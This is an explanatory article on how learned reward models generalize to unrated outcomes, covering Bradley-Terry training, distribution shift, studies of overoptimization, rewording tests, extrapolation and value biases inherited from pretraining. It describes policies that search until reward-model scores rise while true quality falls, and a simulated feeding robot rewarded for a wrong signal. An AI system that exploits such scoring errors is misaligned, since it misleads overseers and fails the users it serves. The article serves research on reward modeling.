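# How learned reward models judge outcomes unlike any that people have rated

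## What a reward model is and what counts as an unfamiliar outcome

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgments to give any outcome a numerical score for how good people would find it. AI developers use reward models where there is no answer key, such as for judging whether a story is engaging, which a program cannot check the way it checks a sum. The evaluators who supply the judgments see only a small sample of outcomes, but the finished model scores any outcome it receives.

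*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public collection of such judgments from the chip maker NVIDIA. More than 6,400 people compared answers that 17 language models had written to general questions, science problems, programming tasks and requests in 13 languages besides English. The collection holds 40,476 pairs of answers. Suppose a user asks for a plan to release an engineered gene into a wild insect population, and no evaluator has compared two plans of that kind. A reward model trained on the collection will still return a number for the plan, but it is unclear whether that number can be trusted.

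How a reward model judges unfamiliar outcomes matters because rating outcomes is one of the main ways to tell an AI system what people want without describing every situation in advance. If ratings determine the value of only those outcomes that resemble the rated ones, what people want in the situations nobody thought to describe is still unspecified.

Describing them all is hopeless, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They take the case of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, the reward function contains no term for vases, and the robot knocks the vase over. A hired mover with an equally silent contract would walk around it, because law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. (Economists also have an irrelevance theorem, on which parties who can foresee their payoffs may,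 under certain conditions, not need to describe the situations at all.)

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning the reward from people's feedback instead of writing it down. They assume that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behavior. If the second assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves, and some of its outcomes will surprise them. Leike and colleagues want such surprises, and give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, and it changed the course of the game. A reward model that works only on familiar outcomes would therefore fail to serve much of the purpose of reward modeling. Leike and colleagues want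 the reward model to be accurate on states the system has never visited, both to draw the system toward good ones and to keep it away from bad ones, but they say it is unclear how to achieve this in a principled way.

### How choices become scores

To produce training data for a reward model, evaluators compare two answers to the same prompt (the user's request) and say which is better. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", then averaged the three judgments that agreed most. The reward model is usually an existing language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

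Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models, gives the standard form. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′ with scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′),

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

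If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people's preferences will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer the higher-scored answer. The chance rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

Training adjusts the network until the choices that evaluators really made come out as probable. For a pair in which they chose y⁺ over y⁻, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

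−log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and the total loss is the average over all pairs. When the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. When it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore change it very little, and pairs it has the wrong way round change it a lot.

The formula allows for evaluators who disagree or make mistakes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, make this explicit by dividing the gap by a noise scale, β. When β is 2, a gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer only 62% of the time. The score therefore tracks how reliably people would choose one answer over another, which is not quite the same as how much better the answer is. Almost everyone will pick the version of a letter without the typo, even though the typo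 hardly matters. Wang and colleagues used a variant of the loss that gives more weight to strongly stated preferences, which helps somewhat.

Since only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula, training on pairs fixes nothing else. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, spell this out: add any constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, and the model fits the judgments exactly as well as before. Say that two soup recipes score 4 and 3, while two letters to a landlord score −1 and −2. Nothing in the evaluators' choices makes the worse soup better than the better letter, and nothing makes zero a pass mark. (Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", do not have this problem.)

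A reward model might rank two plans for releasing a gene sensibly but give both high scores, even though any evaluator would have rejected both. Wang and colleagues let their evaluators mark that neither answer was valid, but then removed every pair that even one evaluator had marked this way. A network trained on the remaining pairs learns which of two answers is better but gets no direct evidence that both are unacceptable.

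### What developers do with the scores

One use of a reward model, called best-of-n, needs no further training. The policy (the system whose behavior the scores are meant to improve) writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the policy itself changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, so that training maximizes

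average score − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. It is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. The lower λ is, the further the policy can move from the starting policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

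Best-of-n also moves the outputs, but by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.8 for n = 16, about 6 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Overoptimization means searching so far that true quality falls while the score still rises.

Either way, the answers that the reward model scores stop resembling the ones that people rated, even if users keep asking the same questions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalization gap as the mismatch between how well it predicts preferences on its training data and how well it does so on the optimized policy's answers. More generally, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on is called distribution shift.

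The KL penalty limits the shift, but it measures distance from the starting policy, which, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, usually has not written any of the rated answers. In the NVIDIA work, for example, none of the 17 models whose answers the evaluators compared was a Llama model, yet Wang and colleagues used the resulting scores to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The policy's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Evidently, a good reward model can still work when the answers come from a new model but cover much the same topics.

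### Measuring errors with a gold reward model

Measuring a reward model's errors requires a true value to compare with its score. Human ratings are expensive, especially when a search produces thousands of new answers, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and had been trained on human ratings, and the researchers treated its scores as the true values. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then had a policy search for answers that a small model scored highly. They could compare the two models' scores at every stage of the search, after shifting them so that the starting policy averaged zero on each. The gap between the two shows how far the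 small model's score overstates the gold one.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design on a larger scale in 2026. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their small ones have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They also ran a version in which the gold model's labels contained noise that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Eisenstein and colleagues used a related method. They trained small and large reward models on the same judgments, which came from humans in two of their three tasks, and used the large one as the judge. Because two models with the same training data may make the same mistakes, they added a second judge, a general language model that had not been trained on those data.

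The method is cheap and exact, and it has produced most of what researchers know about reward models under heavy search. It is less informative about unfamiliar outcomes because the gold model is a reward model too, so its score for a gene-release plan is as much an extrapolation as the small model's. The experiment measures how far a small network's scores diverge from a large one's, not whether people would agree with the large one. Gao and colleagues name the possible mismatch between the labels and what humans intend as the main limitation of their work.

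### Kinds of unfamiliarity

An unfamiliar outcome ("out-of-distribution" in the technical literature) is one that bears little resemblance to those the evaluators rated. Being unrated does not by itself make an outcome unfamiliar, since nearly every answer that a reward model scores is unrated. Aouad and colleagues show what happens when there is no resemblance to rely on. In their mathematical model, each answer's value is independent of every other's, so the evaluators' comparisons provide no information about an answer that appears in none of them. An outcome can differ from the rated ones in several respects, some much easier to test than others.

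An outcome may be unfamiliar because the prompt is new. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) gave a reward model trained to judge English summaries of English texts some texts in French, Spanish or German, with the summaries still in English. They also paired English texts with summaries in those languages, which let them separate the effect of an unfamiliar prompt from that of an unfamiliar answer.

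An outcome can also have familiar content and new wording. For example, a model may have been trained on "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" and then be given "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." The pair comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), whose *reWordBench* applies 28 such alterations, from paraphrases and typing errors to a change in how a mathematical solution marks its final result. This kind of unfamiliarity takes the least work to test, because the alterations should not change which answer is better and so no one has to collect new judgments.

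New subject areas are a larger step. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts. In one, a reward model learns from programming problems and then has to judge answers about American history. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests whether strong models trained on a weaker model's preference labels carry what they learned from one preference dataset to another. Researchers do need new human judgments for a subject like history, but these are easy to get because plenty of people know some history.

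The remaining kind of unfamiliar outcome has consequences that no evaluator has ever seen. The gene release is an example. Leike and colleagues list introducing a new gene into an ecosystem among the outcomes that people cannot easily judge, because its effects come late. The plan may be written in plain English, answer an ordinary request, and cover a subject that the evaluators know well. Only the consequences of carrying it out are new, and the text may give no sign of them.

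Most experiments test new prompts, new wording or new subjects. New kinds of consequence are the hardest to test, because a test needs a correct verdict to compare with the reward model's score, and no one has lived with the outcome long enough to give one. Clymer and colleagues accept that it is difficult, by definition, to know whether reward models generalize to domains that people cannot measure well. They propose testing analogous cases instead, such as generalization from easy mathematics problems to hard ones. They acknowledge that a language model can do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgments, and that there may be no human judgments to imitate where the consequences are really new.

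Calling a score for such an outcome wrong assumes that there is something the score should match. The usual working assumption is that evaluators would reach some verdict if someone showed them the outcome. In the gene example, this means that people who could see the insects and the crops twenty years on would be able to say which of the two plans they would rather have had. The assumption is a little doubtful even for ordinary data. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which their evaluators still disagreed widely, taking this as a sign that the task was too subjective or that people had missed something important. LeVine and colleagues scrambled the words of some answers so thoroughly that the researchers could no longer say whether the original preference still held.

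## How a reward model computes a score for something nobody rated

A reward model uses the same calculation to score an outcome whether or not people have rated it. No step compares the outcome with the training data.

The prompt and the answer enter the network together as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a pretrained language model, meaning that it has already learned to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. It turns the whole string into a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them, called the representation and written h. The new final layer, the linear head, is another list of the same length, u. To get the score, the model multiplies each number in h by the matching number in u and adds up the results. This is the inner product of the two lists:

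r(x, y) = u · h(x, y) = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_D h_D,

where D is the length of the lists. One can picture u as an arrow, with the score measuring how far h lies in the arrow's direction.

Evaluators' choices determine which direction in the reward model's representation space raises the score. But pretraining has largely determined which texts get similar representations before evaluators compare anything, and this strongly affects the scores of outcomes that nobody rated.

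### What one rated pair does to an unrated outcome

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how training on one pair of answers changes the score of some other answer. They simplify by leaving the network fixed and training only the head. Write h⁺ for the representation of the answer that evaluators chose and h⁻ for that of the answer they rejected. The loss for the pair is −log sigmoid(u · h⁺ − u · h⁻), and its gradient with respect to u is

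−g (h⁺ − h⁻), where g = sigmoid(u · h⁻ − u · h⁺).

The number g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, which is why badly misordered pairs change the model most. A training step moves u a little way against the gradient. If η is the size of the step,

new u = u + ηg (h⁺ − h⁻).

Now take an outcome that nobody rated, with representation h*. Its score was u · h* and is now (new u) · h*, so

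change in score = ηg (h* · h⁺ − h* · h⁻).

The inner product of two representations measures their similarity. The unrated outcome's score therefore rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's, and falls if it is less similar.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers. The first rises with how orderly a plan reads, and the second with how vague it is. Evaluators compare two plans for keeping slugs off lettuces and choose the one at (2, 1) over the one at (1, 2). If u starts at (0, 0), then g is 0.5, and a step of size 0.1 moves u to (0.05, −0.05). The chosen slug plan now scores 0.05. A very orderly gene-release plan at (3, 1) scores 0.10, twice as much as the plan evaluators chose, although the calculation included nothing about insects or ecosystems. A real representation also contains numbers that vary with subject matter, but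 they affect the score only to the extent that they differed between chosen and rejected answers.

Adding up all the steps gives the score of the unrated outcome at the end of training:

u₀ · h* + Σ cᵢ (h* · hᵢ⁺ − h* · hᵢ⁻),

where u₀ is the head before training, i runs over the rated pairs, and cᵢ is the total of ηg over every step on pair i. In effect each rated pair casts a vote on the new outcome, weighted by similarity and by how much trouble the pair gave during training. An outcome inherits its score from whatever the network represents as similar to it. If its representation has nothing in common with any of the differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, the votes are all zero and the score is whatever the untrained head happened to give.

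Developers usually train the network as well as the head, which changes the representations. Razin and colleagues note that this adds terms to the formula that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. They trained the whole model in their experiments, and the results were still close to what the fixed-network formula predicts.

### Scores that follow meaning and scores that follow wording

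A reward model with a head is called explicit. A language model can also serve as a reward model without one. Developers train it directly on the evaluators' choices, so that it becomes more likely to write the chosen answers and less likely to write the rejected ones (a method called direct preference optimization). The score is then

r(x, y) = c × log(P_trained(y | x) / P_start(y | x)),

where c is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it much more probable than it was at the start. Reward models of this sort are called implicit.

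Explicit and implicit models can share the same language model, rated pairs and loss, yet differ in how well they judge new answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but that the explicit model did better in over 90% of comparisons on unfamiliar datasets.

Razin and colleagues found a task for which one popular explanation fails. The explanation is that an implicit model has the harder job, because it must learn to write good answers while an explicit model only has to recognize them. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. The researchers trained both kinds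 of model on 1,000 pairs of routes, one a Hamiltonian cycle and one not. On new networks, the implicit model picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. But when the implicit model had to write its own routes, none was a Hamiltonian cycle, so it had learned to recognize them without learning to produce them.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models handle wording. In an explicit model, a rated pair affects the scores of other answers through h. Since h largely encodes meaning, raising the score of a good answer also raises the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit model's score comes from the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "yes" at some point in a sentence lowers the probability of "certainly" at the same point, even though the two mean nearly the same. For one-word answers with a fixed network, Razin and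 colleagues prove that an implicit model never exceeds 50% accuracy, or chance level, on words absent from its training data.

The researchers then trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, using stock phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "My judgement: no". Both kinds learned these perfectly. When the researchers swapped in new phrases with the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still got every pair right. The implicit models got about 2% right, much worse than guessing, because training had pushed the scores of the reworded agreements below those of the reworded disagreements.

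More realistic tests gave more mixed results. Razin and colleagues started from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained reward models on either 2,000 pairs of chat answers or 1,000 pairs of solutions to math problems. They also included an explicit generative model, which has no linear head. Developers ask it whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of model ordered correctly.

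| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit, linear head | Explicit, generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Math | New math pairs | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Math | A different math benchmark | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

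As the theory predicts, the explicit models did better than the implicit ones when chat answers were reworded or translated into French or Spanish, although they too lost accuracy. They lost this advantage in new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better on math and code, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why. Lin and colleagues had found that explicit models did better on unfamiliar data, but they tested only chat, summaries and answers to questions, which may be why the results differ.

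The bottom row is the most worrying for unfamiliar outcomes. A linear-head model that ordered 97% of new math pairs correctly did no better than chance on average when the subject changed, and the generative version fell from 98% to 56%. The formula suggests that this happens because math pairs differ mainly in whether the solution is right, so training points the head in a direction that separates right solutions from wrong ones. Two chat answers may differ in tone, detail or relevance, and the math pairs contain no information about whether those differences should raise or lower the score.

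The average hides some variation. The linear-head models scored 60% on code and slightly below 50% on chat, and four of the five test sets behind the average are versions of the same chat questions. The training sets were also small, with 1,000 or 2,000 pairs compared with the 40,476 in NVIDIA's collection, and the math set covered a single subject. The row shows that a reward model can be nearly perfect on familiar pairs and no better than chance on others, but not that every reward model fails outside its training subjects.

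### What happens far from the data

The formula bases an outcome's score on those of similar rated outcomes, but it doesn't show what happens when no rated outcome is very similar. Two results about neural networks in general are relevant here, and they seem at first to conflict.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple feedforward networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Because of this design, if an input moves far enough from the origin in a single direction, every unit ends up permanently on or off, and from then on the output changes along a straight line. Xu and colleagues show that the straight line also begins early. They prove this for very wide two-layer networks trained with a squared-error loss in very small steps. In experiments with deeper and narrower networks, predictions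 became almost perfectly straight just outside the range of the training data, whatever curve the network had learned inside it.

Straight-line extrapolation is correct only if the true function is also linear. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square root functions, but they extrapolated linear functions correctly when the training data covered every direction. When an input was always positive or never varied in the training data, the networks often got even linear functions wrong. Covering every direction is hard because real data leave out many combinations. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

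A straight line is a bad way to extrapolate human values. It keeps rising at the same rate, while the benefit of more of a good thing usually grows more and more slowly, rather like a square root.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found instead that the predictions of deep networks drifted toward a constant as images or texts became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, this would be roughly the average age in its training data. Kang and colleagues observed the drift on eight datasets, with three kinds of loss and several network designs.

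One explanation for how a network scores unfamiliar inputs is that its internal representations of them are smaller. After training, each layer responds strongly to a fairly small set of patterns. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the final output depends mostly on constants built into the network. Those constants turn out to be close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input.

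The two results describe different ways an input can be far from the data. Xu and colleagues let the input numbers grow without limit in one direction, which is impossible for an image because pixels have a maximum brightness. The images in Kang and colleagues' experiments became strange by losing the patterns that the network had learned to detect. Text is more like these images, since an odd answer still consists of ordinary tokens. Language models such as Llama also rescale their representations before the last layer, so neither h nor the score can grow indefinitely. Within that limit, the score still follows a straight line as h moves in one direction, because the head is exactly linear in h. This is how the very orderly gene-release plan came to score higher than the slug plan.

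Predictions that drift toward a constant can be a safer kind of error. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible label of an image, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A random guess among ten labels earns −3.5 on average, so as the images got noisier, the predictions moved toward −3.5 for every label and the system declined more often, even though nobody had trained it to be cautious about noise.

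A reward model trained on pairs has no such cautious default. If it ignored its input, it would give every answer the same score, and any score would produce the same loss because the loss depends only on differences between scores. That constant score might be higher than the scores of many good answers. Kang and colleagues did not test a loss of this kind, and their only test on text used product reviews, so it is uncertain how far reward models drift toward a constant score, if they do at all.

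The drift also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images to fool a network, the representations grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces. The network that estimated ages gave higher ages as the noise increased, and the researchers suspect it was treating rough texture as wrinkles.

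A neural network's output drifts toward a constant when an input lacks the patterns the network learned. A reward model's score for a gene-release plan probably wouldn't drift this way, because a plan with sensible headings and a list of precautions contains many familiar patterns, however new its consequences would be.

### Scoring every one-word answer

If the arguments so far are right, a reward model's scores for unrated outcomes will reflect associations in the training data and in the pretrained network. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined such scores in ten reward models from the public leaderboard RewardBench, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000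 tokens for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma. The vocabularies include word fragments, emoji and bits of code, so evaluators can have rated very few of these answers.

Much of the result is sensible. Cheerful words scored well, and when the researchers changed "greatest" to "worst", unpleasant words scored well instead. But the models' scores differed considerably. One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes, while most of the Llama-based model's lowest scores went to scraps of code.

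The word "homosexuals" was among those scraps, with a score of −11.31. Only a fragment of code scored lower, and "jihadists" scored slightly higher. The Gemma-based model also gave "blacks" one of its lowest scores. Probably no evaluator ever expressed such a judgment about this question. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the answers evaluators reject, because many of those answers are abusive. Under the formula, if the representation of an abusive answer partly resembles that of the bare word, each rejection of such an answer slightly lowers the word's score, even on a prompt unrelated to abuse.

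Christian and colleagues also found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones, partly because common words have more cheerful meanings on average. After they allowed for this, frequency still raised the score in eight of the ten models for "the worst thing ever", but in only two for "the best thing ever". They suspect that the effect comes from the pretrained language model, which has learned to assign higher probabilities to common words.

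People don't use reward models to score one-word answers in practice, but this test covered every answer of that length. The researchers could therefore see the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, including ones a language model might not have written. Searches for high-scoring answers several tokens long found similar patterns.

### Values that come from pretraining

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" is odd because the same developer trained both models on the same preference data. The obvious possible cause is the language model each was built on. The 2025 study could not determine whether it was, because models close together on the leaderboard also ranked words similarly, and leaderboard position explained most of the resemblance. Most of the same researchers studied the question again the next year.

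In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement and independence, with words such as "success" and "freedom". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". They used 54 versions of a prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged between three and four communion words and a little over two agency words.

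The same split appears in the language models before any reward training. Asked for the greatest thing ever, Llama models give relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma models to communion words, even when they have only been pretrained. When the researchers compared "Freedom" with "Love", they found a gap in the same direction for all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and it mostly widened as the models got larger.

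To test whether ratings would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and training settings. With about 77,000 rated pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then persisted. In a separate series of runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the difference, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. NVIDIA's collection has fewer than half that many, but its pairs and language model differ enough that the comparison is only suggestive.

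Training on 100,000 pairs did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different language models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both the Llama- and Gemma-based models after that much training. Two models from another developer, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer had used a technique that keeps the language model able to write, which may also have preserved the bias.

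These experiments cover one contrast of values, and the researchers trained only small models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Ranking "freedom" above "love" as a one-word answer may also reveal little about how a model will score a real plan. Still, the mechanism does not depend on the length of the answer. Where the rated pairs give little guidance, the score depends on which rated answers the model treats as similar, and that comes largely from pretraining. Choosing between two gene-release plans, for example, might mean weighing each farmer's freedom to refuse against the benefit to the whole district. A developer who switched from Llama to Gemma and kept every rating could change which plan scores higher.

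## Why the same ratings fit many different valuations

Suppose every plan has two features, x₁ (how careful it sounds) and x₂ (how well it would turn out). Evaluators have rated three plans, at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), as 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The two features are equal in each of these plans, so at least four simple valuations match the ratings perfectly.

| Valuation | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | New plan at (3, 0) |
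|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2x₂ − x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

The new plan sounds very careful and would turn out badly. Depending on the valuation, it is better than every rated plan, level with the worst, or worse than all of them. In fact any valuation of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ fits the ratings and gives the new plan a score of 3a, so the ratings are compatible with any score whatsoever. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a more general version of this puzzle.)

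More ratings of the same kind don't help, because all of these valuations give a plan at (5, 5) a score of 5. Rating a single plan with unequal features would help a great deal. If evaluators rated a plan at (2, 1) as 1, then a would have to be 0, and x₂ would be the only valuation that still fit.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Here the unknowns are the two weights, and every rating of a plan whose two features are equal gives the same equation, that the weights add up to 1.

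Something very similar happened with a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons of the robot's movements, which they generated from a known true reward. In nearly all the movements, the spoon approached from in front of the face. On such data it makes little difference whether the model measures the distance to the mouth or the signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. The model learned something close to the signed distance, so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth.

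The reward model ordered 97.6% of new test pairs correctly, but a robot trained on its scores succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The model still gave the worse robot a higher average score, 277 against 124. In a task where a robot scratches an itch, the model's test accuracy was 92.8%, but the resulting robot succeeded only about 1% of the time.

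### What each kind of data cannot detect

A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every other candidate. It is partially identifiable if the data would rule out only some of the others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which candidates remain under several kinds of data. In the paper's setting, an agent moves between states, and the reward for each step depends on the state, the action and the next state.

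Some changes to a reward function are hard to detect because they cancel out. Give every state a number, pay the agent that number when it enters the state, and charge it the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole episode the payments cancel, apart from those at the start and the end. This is called potential shaping, and its general form is

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

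where Φ is the number attached to each state and γ discounts later rewards.

Other changes cancel only on average. Suppose planting a seed leads to a seedling half the time and to nothing otherwise. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two results have the same average as 11 and −9, or −9 and 11. Data that depend only on the average reward for planting cannot distinguish between these three pairs. Finally, a step that never happens can have any reward without affecting the data.

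| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the expert's actions the best ones |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping, moving reward between chance results, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Exact total rewards for whole episodes | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
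| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of episode fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of episode fragments | Rewards for impossible steps, rescaling, and in some environments other changes that keep the order |

Evaluators who sometimes make mistakes provide more information than evaluators who never do, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the rate of mistakes reveals how large the gap between two outcomes is. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order. For example, knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not show whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. Skalse and colleagues point out that the advantage depends heavily on the mistakes following the assumed formula and on having unlimited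 data.

Developers can also ask about single answers, for instance whether an answer passes a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates both a score and a spread for each answer. It proves that two fixed standards are enough to determine both, but only for prompts and answers that could have appeared in the data.

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for most of these kinds of data when the aim is to find the best policy in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are the exception because they give only the order of outcomes, which is not enough to identify the best policy when results depend on chance.

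Harmless ambiguity can matter once the environment changes. Suppose the climate improves and 90% of seeds now sprout. If the rewards for sprouting and failing are 1 and 1, planting is still worth 1 on average. If they are 11 and −9, it is worth 9, and if they are −9 and 11, it is worth −7. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of the results have changed, for any values one chooses, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives planting those values in the new environment. The theorem requires that rewards depend on the result as well as the action, and that the data reflect only averages over results.

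This theorem doesn't apply to comparisons of what really happened, because the evaluators see whether the seed sprouted. But evaluators who compare two written plans for a gene release see no results. If they judge each plan by the results they expect on average, we can infer little from their choices about how they value each result separately. And if the release leads to a state that was impossible before, even unlimited comparisons of earlier episodes don't determine that state's value.

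### Why a low average error may not be enough

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on average and still give the worst answer the highest score. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers from the starting policy have a true value of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining answer has a true value of 0 but a score of 2. The average error is only 0.002, but a system that searches for the highest score will find the rare answer and give it every time. If the bad answer were 100 times rarer, the average error would be 0.00002 and the system would still choose it. For any average error above zero, however small, there are distributions of rated answers on which optimizing the score leads to bad answers.

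With the distribution fixed, a low enough error does guarantee a good choice. The shortfall from the best available value is known as regret. For the regret to be 1, the errors on the chosen answer and the best answer must add up to at least 1. If every answer has a probability of at least p, those two errors contribute at least p to the average. The same reasoning gives

regret ≤ average error / p.

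When p is 1/1,000, an average error of 0.00001 limits the regret to 0.01. The error therefore has to be low enough for the rarest answer the system might choose. If evaluators could never have seen that answer, p is zero and the bound no longer limits the regret.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a related bound for policies that give a mixture of answers. Up to a constant factor,

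average error for the new policy ≤ √(C × mean squared error on rated data),

where the errors are in the gaps between two answers' scores. C is the average, over the new policy's answers, of how many times likelier each answer has become. A policy that always gives the 1-in-1,000 answer has a C of 1,000. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is only 6.9. A KL penalty can therefore charge little for a change that takes the policy far outside the rated data.

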